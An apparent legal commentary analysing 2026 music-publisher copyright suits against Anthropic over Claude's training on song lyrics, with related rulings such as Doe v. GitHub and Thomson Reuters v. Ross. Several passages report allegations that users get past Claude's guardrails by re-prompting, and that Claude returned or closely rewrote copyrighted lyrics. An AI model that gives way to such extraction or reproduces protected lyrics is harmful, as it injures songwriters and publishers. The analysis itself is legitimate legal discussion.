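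Coverage up to early December 2026 did not mention a new amended complaint. Without one, the publishers could still pursue whatever claims survived, and Amodei would remain a defendant on the contributory claim he had not challenged.

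## The BMG and Round Hill suits

BMG sued Anthropic on March 17, 2026, in a case that is also before Lee. Anthropic raises the same objections there as in Concord II to the claims over Claude's answers and removed credits. It challenged those claims in October, when it could cite a new appeals court decision about credits. Round Hill, a smaller publisher, had sued in August. Its lawyer, Richard Busch, made many of the same arguments two months later for the owners of the Presley songs.

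### BMG's songs and where Anthropic allegedly got them

BMG belongs to the German media group Bertelsmann and controls rights in nearly four million compositions. It sued over 493 of them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement*, and says its song lists are examples, not a full count. The songs include "What a Wonderful World", "Kryptonite" and "Uptown Funk". Brittain (2026), in *BMG Sues Anthropic for Using Bruno Mars, Rolling Stones Lyrics*, also names Ariana Grande among the artists.

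BMG's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Books3, the set of pirated books that Ben Mann downloaded in early 2021, includes two of these songs, "You Can't Always Get What You Want" in a Rolling Stones sheet music anthology and "Beauty and a Beat" in a Justin Bieber songbook. It also alleges that the YouTube subtitles in The Pile, which come from 173,651 videos, contain the lyrics to two others, "7 Rings" and "Rain on Me".

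The Books3 allegation is the strongest of these, because Alsup had already described Anthropic's download of Books3 in Bartz. BMG mainly has to show which books the collection contained. Anthropic certified in the Bartz settlement that it had trained no commercially released model on the LibGen or PiLiMi files, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. That certification does not cover Books3.

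But BMG names only a handful of songs this way. For most of the 493, it infers that Common Crawl copied the lyrics from licensed sites such as LyricFind and Musixmatch. That inference is reasonable for hits, since Anthropic said in a 2021 research paper that it had used Common Crawl, but it is weaker for obscure songs.

BMG also objects to Anthropic's scanning of print books that it had bought and cut up, which BMG believes included songbooks. Alsup held that this scanning was fair use, so BMG needs Lee to disagree with him.

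At $150,000 each, 493 songs would bring $73.95 million. BMG wants up to $150,000 per song for "each distinct infringing activity", so torrenting a song and training on it would bring separate awards. Separate awards are very hard to get under the Copyright Act, which provides one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work".

### The unanswered letter

BMG says Anthropic never sought or discussed a license for BMG's songs. BMG sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter on December 24, 2025, and says it got no reply. The complaint describes no offer from either side.

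Anthropic's silence has little bearing on fair use, since the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that fair use requires no permission. It could matter more for damages, because continuing to copy after a warning looks willful. But Anthropic could respond that Judge Alsup had ruled for it on training six months before the letter.

BMG does license AI companies. On August 12 it made a deal with Suno, which generates songs from text prompts, and the deal also settled Suno's past use of BMG's catalog, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. This suggests that BMG might accept a similar deal from Anthropic, though a music generator has a more obvious need for BMG's songs than a general chatbot does. BMG expected to complete a merger with Concord in the last quarter of 2026. The merged company would have an interest in three of the suits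 against Anthropic and could try to settle its part in all three together.

### What BMG says about Claude's answers

BMG alleges on information and belief that users asked Claude for songs such as "Uptown Funk" and received all or much of the lyrics. The original complaint does not quote any answer in which Claude reproduced a BMG lyric.

It has more detail about what happened inside Anthropic. In February 2022, cofounder Tom Brown allegedly asked Claude for the lyrics to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row". Another employee asked for a poem made of fragments of classic songs by the Beatles, Dylan and others. Workers whom Anthropic paid to improve Claude's answers asked it to rewrite "Listen" in Eminem's style and "Not Afraid" in Beyoncé's.

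These messages could help BMG on the question of who makes the copy, because they suggest that Anthropic's staff expected Claude to supply lyrics on request. But they do not show Claude returning a BMG song, and an engineer may also ask for a famous lyric to test whether a model has memorized it.

BMG cites Anthropic's terms of service as evidence that the company knows ordinary use of Claude infringes copyright. Since December 2023, Anthropic has promised in those terms to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over their authorized use of Claude. This is weak evidence, because corporate customers worried about being sued want such promises, and a company can make them even if it expects to win the lawsuits.

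The argument supported BMG's claims that Anthropic was contributorily and vicariously liable for users' infringement, which BMG filed eight days before the Supreme Court decided Cox. BMG has apparently dropped both claims, since its claim over credits was fifth in the original complaint and is third in the amended one. Concord, Universal and ABKCO dropped the same two claims from Concord I in April.

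### Anthropic's October motion

The amended complaint gives six examples of Claude's answers. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic filed a 16-page motion challenging them, as summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). The motion asks Lee to permanently dismiss the output claim for every Claude model released after the publishers filed Concord I in October 2023, and to dismiss the whole claim over copyright management information (CMI). It does not ask her to dismiss the training claim. The hearing is on February 24, 2027.

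Anthropic says all six examples come from a 2023 declaration by an investigator in Concord I. BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic's argument is good, because an old model's answers are weak evidence of what a new model with better filters will produce. BMG will probably reply with its allegation that the newer guardrails block only the songs in Concord I, which would be much more convincing if BMG attached a recent answer from Claude.

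Winning this part of the motion might not reduce the damages Anthropic could owe, because the claims over older models and over training would continue, and either could support the full award for each song. The win would matter more for an injunction. BMG wants an order that stops Claude from infringing its lyrics, and courts issue such orders to prevent future harm. Anthropic has retired its 2023 models, so evidence about them alone would give a judge little reason to restrict the current ones.

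The November 4 order in Concord II may show how Lee will treat the argument. Anthropic made a similar argument in that case, and the order dismissed claims with leave to amend, Law360 reported.

### Doe v. GitHub

For the CMI claim, Anthropic relies on a case about computer code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. Many programmers who post code there let anyone reuse it as long as their name and copyright notice stay with it. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, a paid tool that writes code, using a model trained on billions of lines from public projects. Anonymous programmers sued all three companies, alleging that Copilot violated Section 1202 by sometimes returning their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices.

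Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024. He reasoned that the programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work", as quoted in Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Eric Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and could therefore sue. But Section 1202 forbids removing or altering credits on a copy of an existing work. According to the programmers' own allegations, Copilot generated new text, which had never contained any credits.

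The court treated Copilot like someone who writes out a song from memory without the songwriter's name. The handwritten copy may still infringe the copyright, but its writer has not removed a credit, as someone would by photocopying the song sheet and cutting off the name.

The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed notices earlier, while preparing code for training. Miller declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given adequate notice that they wanted to pursue it. The Ninth Circuit has therefore not ruled on the main CMI theory in the music suits, that removing credits from training data violates Section 1202.

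Anthropic says the decision supports dismissing BMG's CMI claim in full. It argues that Claude's answers are new works, like Copilot's code. For the training data, it argues instead that BMG has not plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed credits from BMG's songs, or that it had the intent and knowledge that Section 1202 requires.

BMG says Claude's answers leave out the songwriters' names because Anthropic removed them before training. If so, the answers never contained those names, and under *GitHub* BMG will probably lose the part of its claim that concerns the answers.

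The same account supports the rest of the claim because it places the removal of credits in the training data, where *GitHub* does not help Anthropic. BMG can cite Lee's October 2025 ruling in Concord I, which, according to Loeb & Loeb, let a claim over the choice of extraction tool continue. BMG also relies on a separate part of Section 1202 that forbids distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed their credits. To apply that part to Claude's answers, BMG would have to persuade Lee that each answer is a copy of the stripped lyric rather than a new text.

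Supporters of the decision differ mainly in tone. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the court stopped an attempt to turn a narrow law into a new source of liability. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, is more careful in *Doe v. Github* (2026), noting that close similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed credits. A lyric that Claude returns word for word could therefore help BMG prove what happened to the training data, even if the answer itself is not a violation.

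### Round Hill's 500 songs

Round Hill sued Anthropic and Suno on August 17, 2026, in separate cases in the Northern District of California. Six Round Hill companies hold rights in 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings. Their complaint against Anthropic lists 500 compositions, including "Total Eclipse of the Heart", the Goo Goo Dolls' "Iris" and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)". *Round Hill Sues Anthropic, Suno Over AI Copyright Claims* (Chakraborty, 2026) also mentions songs by the Kinks.

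Round Hill says the case could be worth $1 billion, but the songs on its list would bring at most $75 million. To reach $1 billion, it would need almost 6,700 works, each awarded the maximum for willful infringement. Round Hill calls the list a "bellwether" and plans to add "potentially ten thousand or more" works, including recordings. Recordings are relevant to the case against Suno, which generates audio. To sue Anthropic over them, Round Hill would have to allege that Anthropic copied the sound and not just the words.

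Busch's two complaints against Anthropic make the same three claims, and they differ from BMG's.

| | BMG | Round Hill | Presley song owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs listed | 493 | 500 | 274 |
| Maximum at $150,000 per song | $73.95 million | $75 million | $41.1 million |
| Separate torrenting claim | Yes | No | No |
| Claims over users' infringement | In the original complaint | No | No |
| Bypassing access controls | No | Yes | Yes |
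| Removing credits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Busch drafted both complaints after Cox, which may explain why neither accuses Anthropic of contributing to its users' infringement. In the Suno case, he does accuse Bright Data, which allegedly supplied tools for scraping music, of contributory infringement. Round Hill says Bright Data's services "are only good for copyright infringement", wording that closely follows the Cox test for a service tailored to infringement.

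Round Hill sued two months before the third anniversary of Concord I, so it avoids the late-filing argument that Anthropic could make against the Presley song owners.

Round Hill treats each new Claude model as a separate act of copying and names four from June and July 2026, including Fable 5 and Opus 5. But if Anthropic trained those models after Alsup's ruling, it is harder to prove that the copying for them was willful.

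Round Hill says it wants a trial and chose Busch for that reason. Its founder, Josh Gruss, said the company would not accept a resolution that deprived songwriters and artists of their "rightful share of compensation". His statement does not rule out a settlement that pays them.

### Round Hill's case against fair use

Round Hill argues that keeping unlicensed songs indefinitely fails every fair-use factor, because "the purpose is acquisitive rather than transformative" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026). Alsup's ruling on the pirated library supports this argument for songbooks from LibGen, but much less for lyrics from free websites.

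The complaint also quotes Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, who called "illicit, adversarial distillation" intellectual property theft. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and Heck was responding to accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had done this to Anthropic's Fable. The comparison might appeal to a jury, but it has little to do with the four fair use factors, and a company can object to covert use of its product while believing that training on public text is fair.

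The hh-rlhf dataset, which Anthropic published in 2022, is more useful evidence. It contains pairs of answers, marked to show which one a human reviewer preferred. Developers use such data to train models to give answers like the preferred ones. In one pair, a user asked for a short story based on the lyrics to "Eleanor Rigby". The reviewer preferred the answer that supplied a story over one that pointed the user to an article about writing from song lyrics. Round Hill says this proves that Anthropic "deliberately trained Claude to commit copyright infringement".

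One pair cannot prove that. The reviewer may have preferred the answer because it did what the user asked, and a story inspired by a lyric may not infringe. "Eleanor Rigby" is also not a Round Hill song. But if reviewers preferred the answer that copied lyrics in many pairs, that would undermine Anthropic's argument that users alone cause the copying.

### When a rewritten song infringes

Round Hill's evidence includes a conversation in which someone asked Claude to rewrite three of the publisher's songs "for a modern audience". Claude did so, then said its "renders" stayed very close to the originals, with the same structure and lightly reworded hooks. It added that this was "edging past 'inspired by' into reproducing the copyrighted song".

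The Presley complaint describes an exchange with the same request and the same unusual word, "renders", so it may well be the same conversation. If it is, the songs in it belonged to Round Hill, and the exchange does not show that Claude rewrote anything Presley sang.

Claude's comment is not a confession by Anthropic. A language model can give a confident legal opinion about its own text and be wrong, and it may give one because the user's questions invited it. A court would have to compare the three rewrites with the original lyrics.

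A song can still be a derivative work even if every word of the original has been changed. The first example in the Copyright Act's definition is a translation, which may share no words with the original.

In a hypothetical song, a man waits at a station for a woman who never comes, reads her old letter under a broken clock and finally boards the wrong train. Anyone may write another song about waiting for a lover at a station. But a version in modern slang that keeps the letter, the clock and the wrong train in the same order copies the songwriter's choices, even if every line is different.

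Some of the features in Claude's comment are stronger evidence than others under this test. Thousands of songs share a structure of verses, choruses and a bridge, so nobody owns it. Reworded hooks are better evidence, but some hooks are too ordinary to protect. James Brown's publisher cannot own the words "I feel good", for example. The strongest case would be a rewrite that follows the original line by line, with the same images and jokes.

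In the Ninth Circuit, the comparison has two parts. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of the works' protected elements, often with help from experts. Under the intrinsic test, a jury then decides whether an ordinary audience would find the works substantially similar. In September 2026, a photographer who had lost a trial over a tattoo of Miles Davis asked a larger panel of the court to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. Without it, these disputes would depend more on expert analysis and less on a jury's overall impression, which could matter to a trial lawyer like Busch.

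Coverage of Round Hill's filing included no response from Anthropic. The company could reuse its argument from Concord I, as summarized by PayAuthors, that users cause any lyric Claude returns. That argument is stronger for these rewrites than for a request that accidentally produces "American Pie", because the user picked the songs. Round Hill can reply, like the Presley song owners, that a user who types only a title writes none of the lyric.

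Anthropic could also argue that a rewrite is fair use, and Lee has said that "mash-up" lyrics might be. A simple modernization is harder to defend because it is not a parody like the one in *Campbell*. In *Dr. Seuss v. Penguin Books* (1997), the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair-use defense for a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder case in the style of *The Cat in the Hat*, because the book did not comment on Dr. Seuss's work. Updating "Iris" for younger listeners does not comment on the song either, and Round Hill could license someone to do it.

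Claude gave its warning after the user had already received the lyrics. Round Hill can ask why Anthropic did not make Claude check before answering, since the warning shows that the model can recognize a rewrite that is too close.

### Another music company's suit in October

Another music company sued Anthropic shortly before the Presley song owners did. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* identifies it only as "a music holdings company". The company alleges that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet, removed their copyright management information (CMI) and trained Claude on them. The alleged piracy could be torrenting songbooks, which would make the case similar to Bartz, or scraping lyrics from websites.

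## The August 2026 suit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell

On August 28, 2026, eleven days after Round Hill sued, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed a joint suit over far more songs. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), No. 5:26-cv-09217, lists 35 publishing companies as plaintiffs and covers "tens of thousands" of compositions. Dario Amodei and Ben Mann are defendants alongside Anthropic, as in Concord II. Universal had been suing since 2023, so the new suit put the publishing arms of all three major music companies in court against Anthropic, as Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) points out.

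### The three majors and the songs they share

Twenty-four of the plaintiffs are on Sony's side, including the old EMI catalogs, Motown's publisher Jobete, and several Hipgnosis funds, which bought hit songs as investments. The eleven on Warner's side include Gene Autry's company, which is why "Here Comes Santa Claus" is in the complaint.

Some of the songs are already in other suits, including "Eye of the Tiger" in Concord II and "Uptown Funk" in BMG's case. They overlap because a song with several writers often has several publishers, each of which owns a share of the same composition. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* points to a song's separate copyrights as a cause of multiple suits, but that does not explain the overlap here.

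Anthropic could therefore settle with Universal and still face Sony over the same lyric. The Copyright Act allows one statutory award per work in each "action", so co-owners in separate suits may each seek one. Anthropic would presumably argue that they should share a single award.

Matt Oppenheim's firm represents the publishers in this case, as it does in Concord I and Concord II. Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026) attributes the shape of the new complaint to the two book rulings. The complaint opens with piracy, which cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and has a section on market dilution, which Judge Chhabria thought could defeat a fair use defense.

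### How Anthropic allegedly got the lyrics

Section 107 does not expressly require a fair use to begin with a lawful copy. Europe's exception for text and data mining requires lawful access, according to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*. American judges must decide how much a copy's source matters, and the two book rulings differ on this. Complete Music Update reads Bartz as allowing training only on legitimately sourced copies, but Judge Alsup left open the status of pirated copies used only for training.

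| Alleged source | Main evidence in the complaint | What the book rulings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Torrented songbooks | Catalogs of LibGen and PiLiMi | Not fair use in Bartz, fair use in Kadrey |
| Lyrics websites | Anthropic's statements that it runs a web crawler | Neither judge ruled on lyrics websites |
| Common Crawl and YouTube captions | Anthropic's 2021 paper and an internal memo | Neither judge ruled on these copies |
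| Books3 | Alsup's findings and an internal memo | Disputed, as with torrented books |
| Printed songbooks, bought and scanned | A 2024 planning document | Fair use in Bartz, not at issue in Kadrey |

#### Torrented songbooks

The publishers say that catalogs of the shadow libraries LibGen and PiLiMi list hundreds of books containing their songs, including *The Beatles Complete Scores* and a Taylor Swift songbook. Anthropic's own files would be better proof of which books it took, because the catalogs show only what the libraries held.

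The publishers' best new evidence against Amodei is Mann's answer to the Concord II complaint, in which Mann admitted discussing the LibGen data with colleagues and wrote that "Dr. Amodei approved". Amodei can still argue that approving a download is not direct infringement, but he would struggle to deny that he was involved. The publishers also attribute the phrase "sketchy AF" to Mann, although one account of Concord II says Amodei called LibGen "sketchy".

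Anthropic denies training its commercial models on these files. The publishers allege that it did so indirectly, by training a research model on the pirated text, having a model of that kind write "synthetic data", and training at least one commercial Claude model on the result. Lyrics could have reached Claude this way if the research model repeated them word for word, but the publishers would have trouble finding their songs in the synthetic data if it contained only new text.

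This allegation could also help Anthropic. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their final purpose, and the publishers are now supplying evidence that Anthropic used its pirated books for training.

The publishers also allege that Anthropic used their works in Claude's guardrails. A filter that blocks copied text may need the original for comparison. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit held that storing student essays to detect plagiarism was fair use, so the guardrails may be the easiest use for Anthropic to defend. Winning on that point would not necessarily excuse the original downloads.

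#### Lyrics websites

The publishers allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from the licensed sites Musixmatch and LyricFind and from elsewhere on the internet. They cite Anthropic's statement that its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects training data from public websites. The statement makes the allegation plausible but does not show which lyrics pages the crawler visited.

Anthropic argues that lyrics are free online. The publishers respond that licensed sites sell advertising beside the lyrics and typically return part of the revenue to rights holders. They add that a license to display lyrics does not let someone else copy them in bulk to train a model.

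*Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that Musixmatch's user agreement also forbids scraping. But breaking a website's terms is not in itself copyright infringement, and the agreement is with Musixmatch, not the publishers. The Supreme Court also doubted in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that bad faith has any role in deciding fair use.

A page on a licensed site therefore supports a piracy argument less than a stolen songbook does. It may be more useful for proving market harm, because it shows that companies already pay for lyrics, although neither Alsup nor Chhabria counted lost training fees as such harm. If Anthropic copied lyrics from an unlicensed fan site, nobody had paid to display them, but anyone could still read them.

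Unlike Richard Busch's clients, Sony and Warner do not allege that Anthropic bypassed logins or CAPTCHAs. They therefore don't have to prove that it did, but they give up a claim that might survive a ruling that training is fair use.

#### Common Crawl, The Pile and Books3

The publishers allege that Common Crawl contains lyrics from their licensees' sites and that The Pile contains captions from their music videos. In an unsealed memo, someone at Anthropic questioned the "legal status" of transcribing scraped YouTube videos. That awareness of legal risk could matter for willfulness, but it does not decide whether the copying was fair use.

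Books3 is different because its books were pirated and Anthropic has allegedly admitted training on them. According to the complaint, Anthropic knew that Books3 contained at least "183k pirated books" and praised its "high quality" in an internal memo. The publishers say it includes songbooks with "Maggie May" and "We Are Young". Anthropic's denial about LibGen and PiLiMi does not cover Books3, so a judge may have to decide the question that Alsup left open.

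The publishers also allege that Anthropic still uses The Pile for its newest models. They cite a document from the Bartz record, but it is weak evidence about those models because Alsup ruled in that case a year before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

The publishers' footnotes could help Anthropic argue that some claims were filed too late. They cite Anthropic's December 2021 paper for its use of The Pile and an *Atlantic* article of August 19, 2023 about the pirated books in Books3. If that article started the three-year limitations period, the publishers missed the deadline by nine days. The publishers could reply that an article about authors' books gave them no notice of what Anthropic had done with their songs, and that each new model involved new copying.

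#### Songbooks that Anthropic bought and scanned

Hong describes a public backlash in August over Project Panama, Anthropic's plan to scan and destroy used books. The publishers allege that the scanned books included hundreds of songbooks and sheet music collections, but name none. They quote a 2024 planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." A company might want secrecy because it fears bad publicity or competitors, so the sentence does not show that Anthropic thought scanning was illegal.

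Anthropic may resell or destroy a songbook it has bought, but buying the book does not give it the right to make another copy, so it needs a fair use defense for the scan. Alsup accepted that defense because each scan replaced one paper copy and Anthropic did not distribute the scans. He considered the later training copies separately, and another judge could accept the scanning but reject the training.

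The publishers distinguish Anthropic's project from Google Books, which gave the public a free search tool. The distinction is fair, but Alsup's ruling on scanning did not depend on a public benefit. Two decisions from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, would help the publishers more. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the court ruled against a service for reselling digital songs, even though its software deleted the seller's copy. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), it ruled against an online library that lent out scans of books it held in print. Like Anthropic, both defendants argued that a digital copy merely replaced an existing one. But they supplied copies to the public, while Anthropic kept its scans, and neither decision binds a California court.

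The scanning claim may add little to the damages, since the publishers can recover only one award per song, but it matters for future models. If Alsup was right about both scanning and training, Anthropic could replace a pirated songbook with a cheap used copy and train on that without a license, and the publishers would earn nothing from the sale.

### The lyrics Claude allegedly returned

The publishers name six songs, including "Redbone", "California Gurls" and "We Belong Together", whose lyrics Claude allegedly returned word for word. They take these examples from filings in Concord I and attribute the requests to "third-party users", but they do not quote Claude's answers or say which version of Claude gave them.

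Anthropic may object, as it did in BMG's case, that the examples come from an investigator. If Universal's investigators typed any of these requests, shared ownership creates another problem, because one co-owner of a song may generally copy it without the others' permission.

The complaint quotes an exchange from the early training of Anthropic's models. A model's reply to a contract worker described the model as having "an extensive database of songs and their lyrics" and then gave lyrics to Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah". The worker chose that reply over one with inaccurate lyrics. This is better evidence than Round Hill's "Eleanor Rigby" example, because the worker rewarded an exact copy and the song is on the publishers' own list. But it is only one choice, and the worker may simply have preferred the correct answer. The claim about a database proves little, since models' descriptions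 of themselves are often inaccurate.

The publishers also allege that Claude often adds lyrics when a user asks only for a song's chords. If they can document this, it would weaken Anthropic's argument that users cause the copying, because those users did not ask for lyrics.

The publishers allege that users can get around the guardrails by "re-prompting", or asking again in a different way. They cite a January 2026 paper by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues on extracting books from commercial models. A model that can be made to return long passages of a novel might well return a song's chorus, but the publishers need tests on their own songs.

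The publishers go too far when they list generating "competitive market substitutes" and writing lyrics "in the style of" their songwriters as infringing acts. A new lyric that copies nothing protected does not infringe, even if it competes with an old one, and copyright does not cover style. Market dilution is relevant only as an argument against fair use for the training copies.

### How the claim reaches billions

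The complaint asks for up to $150,000 per song but does not give a total. Music Business Worldwide infers a multi-billion-dollar maximum from the phrase "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000 songs, the maximum is at least $3 billion. The minimum for 20,000 songs, at $750 each, is $15 million. At the Bartz settlement rate of about $3,000 per work, the total would be about $60 million.

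The publishers also want up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright management information (CMI), which could reach $500 million at one violation per song. The list of torrented songs is much shorter, at "hundreds or more", so most of the potential damages depend on the claims about training and Claude's answers.

The publishers argue that $1.5 billion was too small to deter Anthropic and cite a reported valuation of $2 trillion. Courts may consider deterrence when they choose a figure within the statutory range. Even at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round, $3 billion would be about 0.3% of the company's value. But the top rate applies only if the copying was willful, and a defendant's wealth does not make its copying willful.

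The publishers also ask the court to stop the infringement, order the destruction of infringing copies and make Anthropic identify the lyrics it trained on. That last order could be valuable to companies that want to sell licenses, even if the damages were small.

### What it adds to Concord II

The four claims follow the same pattern as Concord II: direct infringement by torrenting, contributory infringement by the two founders, direct infringement by Anthropic through its other copying, and removal of CMI. The new suit mostly adds facts. Sony and Warner name songs that Claude allegedly returned, whereas Anthropic had complained on August 3 that Concord II gave no such example. They also cite Mann's admission and list six Claude models released after the January filing, from Claude 4.6 Opus to Claude Opus 5.

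Their procedural position is also better. Neither company was a plaintiff in Concord I, so Anthropic would find it much harder to argue that they should have raised the torrenting there. Judge Lee refused to let the other publishers add that claim because they had delayed.

### Anthropic's response and the docket

Anthropic told Fortune that it would defend itself "robustly" and called the case "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers, recycling allegations". That description is largely accurate, but similarity to earlier suits is not a defense against new plaintiffs with their own copyrights. Anthropic also cited Bartz to support its position that training is fair use, but that position does not address the claims about torrenting or Claude's answers.

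Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026) included a photograph of Judge Edward M. Chen, which suggests that the court first assigned him the case. Lee already has the two Concord cases and BMG's, so a transfer to her would make sense. Coverage up to early December mentioned no transfer, schedule, answer or motion to dismiss.

If Anthropic files a motion, an obvious target is the allegation that Claude removes credits when it returns a lyric without them. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar theory in *Doe v. GitHub* nineteen days after the publishers sued, but it did not rule on the theory about training data.

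## Whether the fair-use defense is wearing thin

A week after the Presley song owners sued, the technology writer Eric Hal Schwartz welcomed their case in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Anthropic sued for allegedly using 274 Elvis Presley songs in AI training*. The headline ends with "it's about time AI companies faced the music".

Schwartz acknowledges that Anthropic disputes the allegations and that courts are still working out whether training is fair use. He accepts that learning patterns from existing works differs legally from reproducing protected expression, but complains that this distinction has become "a remarkably convenient place" for the AI industry. He concludes that AI companies should have to take copyright seriously, even if that makes their business models more expensive.

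The claim that the fair-use defense is wearing thin can mean that AI companies ought to pay, that the public is losing patience with them, or that they are starting to lose in court. Schwartz's piece is mostly about what the companies ought to do. He accepts that the courts have not settled the question, so he gives little support to the third meaning, which has to be tested against the court decisions.

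### What AI companies owe songwriters

A company can be legally free to use a song and still owe its writer something. According to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026), Anthropic argues that copyright exists to benefit the public rather than authors, and that training on lyrics helps Claude contribute to science, business and education. This is a good reason to allow the training, but it does not explain why songwriters should get nothing for it.

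A court cannot rule that a use is fair but must be paid for. Copyright law does offer that compromise for cover versions. Since 1909, anyone has been allowed to record a song already released on a record by paying a royalty on terms set by law. Presley did not need permission from Leiber and Stoller to record "Hound Dog", but his label had to pay for the song. Congress has created nothing similar for AI training, and a judge cannot create it. Schwartz's moral argument therefore supports a new statute better than it supports a ruling against Anthropic.

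Galbraith (2026) reached a similar conclusion in Salon on the same day, in *Elvis borrowed from Black artists. Now his songs’ owners are suing AI*. Galbraith calls Presley pop culture's most famous "bandit" and still thinks it right to defend his songs against AI. Copyright does not protect style, so Presley could sing like Black blues musicians for free, but he had to pay to record their songs.

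Two opinion pieces are weak evidence that the public has lost patience, and judges are not supposed to decide fair use by public mood. Public mood may influence jurors more. If Anthropic lost on fair use, a jury could award any amount within the wide statutory range for each song.

### Learning patterns and copying words

Copyright does not cover style, so the owners cannot sue a person for studying a hundred Presley songs and learning to write a convincing one. AI companies say models learn in much the same way.

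The comparison leaves out the training copies, which contain the whole lyric. Anthropic needs to show that making those copies was fair use, and it cannot do so just by saying that Claude learned patterns. Learning patterns is the purpose it offers for the copying under the first fair-use factor.

Schwartz is right that the distinction is convenient for AI companies, but Alsup and Chhabria both examined it and found training highly transformative. The main US decisions also concern different kinds of copying, so it is misleading to tally them as wins and losses.

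| Case | Training | How the company got the works | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, 2025, affirmed 2026 | Not fair use | Not a separate issue | Contained none of the plaintiff's text |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, 2025 | Fair use | Scanned purchases fair, pirated library not fair | No infringing outputs alleged |
| Kadrey v. Meta, 2025 | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Downloads fair, uploads undecided | No meaningful copying shown |
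| Concord I | Awaiting a ruling | Torrenting excluded from the case | Awaiting a ruling |
| Record labels v. Suno | Awaiting a ruling | Awaiting a ruling | Awaiting a ruling |

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The best legal evidence that the defense is weakening came on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the legal research startup Ross Intelligence. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, described the June hearing in the case as the first federal appeals argument over fair use in AI training.

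Three University of Toronto students founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask a question in plain language and get relevant passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters already sold Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Court opinions aren't copyrighted, but Thomson Reuters claimed copyright in the headnotes.

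Ross needed examples to teach its software which passages answered which questions, so it hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable form and trained its software on them.

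Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the case for trial in 2023. In February 2025 he reconsidered and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, this was the first US court decision on fair use in AI training. Bibas found that the purpose of the use and its market effect favored Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount used favored Ross.

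The Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), where Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was unfair because Ross used them for a highly similar purpose, aiming to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched.

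#### What Ross means for lyrics

Ross's product never showed customers a headnote, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. The decision therefore rejects the argument that training is always fair use if the finished product repeats none of the plaintiff's work. That should encourage the Presley song owners, whose complaint reportedly includes no example of Claude's output copying one of their songs. Lyrics are also more creative than legal summaries, so the second fair use factor favors their owners more strongly.

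But Anthropic can still distinguish its own case quite easily, because Ross's only product was a rival to Westlaw. Ross's software also found existing passages rather than generating new text, and the court "went out of its way" to point this out, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Still, copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

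A publisher could narrow the gap by comparing Claude only with licensed lyrics websites, as the Concord I plaintiffs do. It would still need evidence that customers left those websites for Claude, as law firms left Westlaw.

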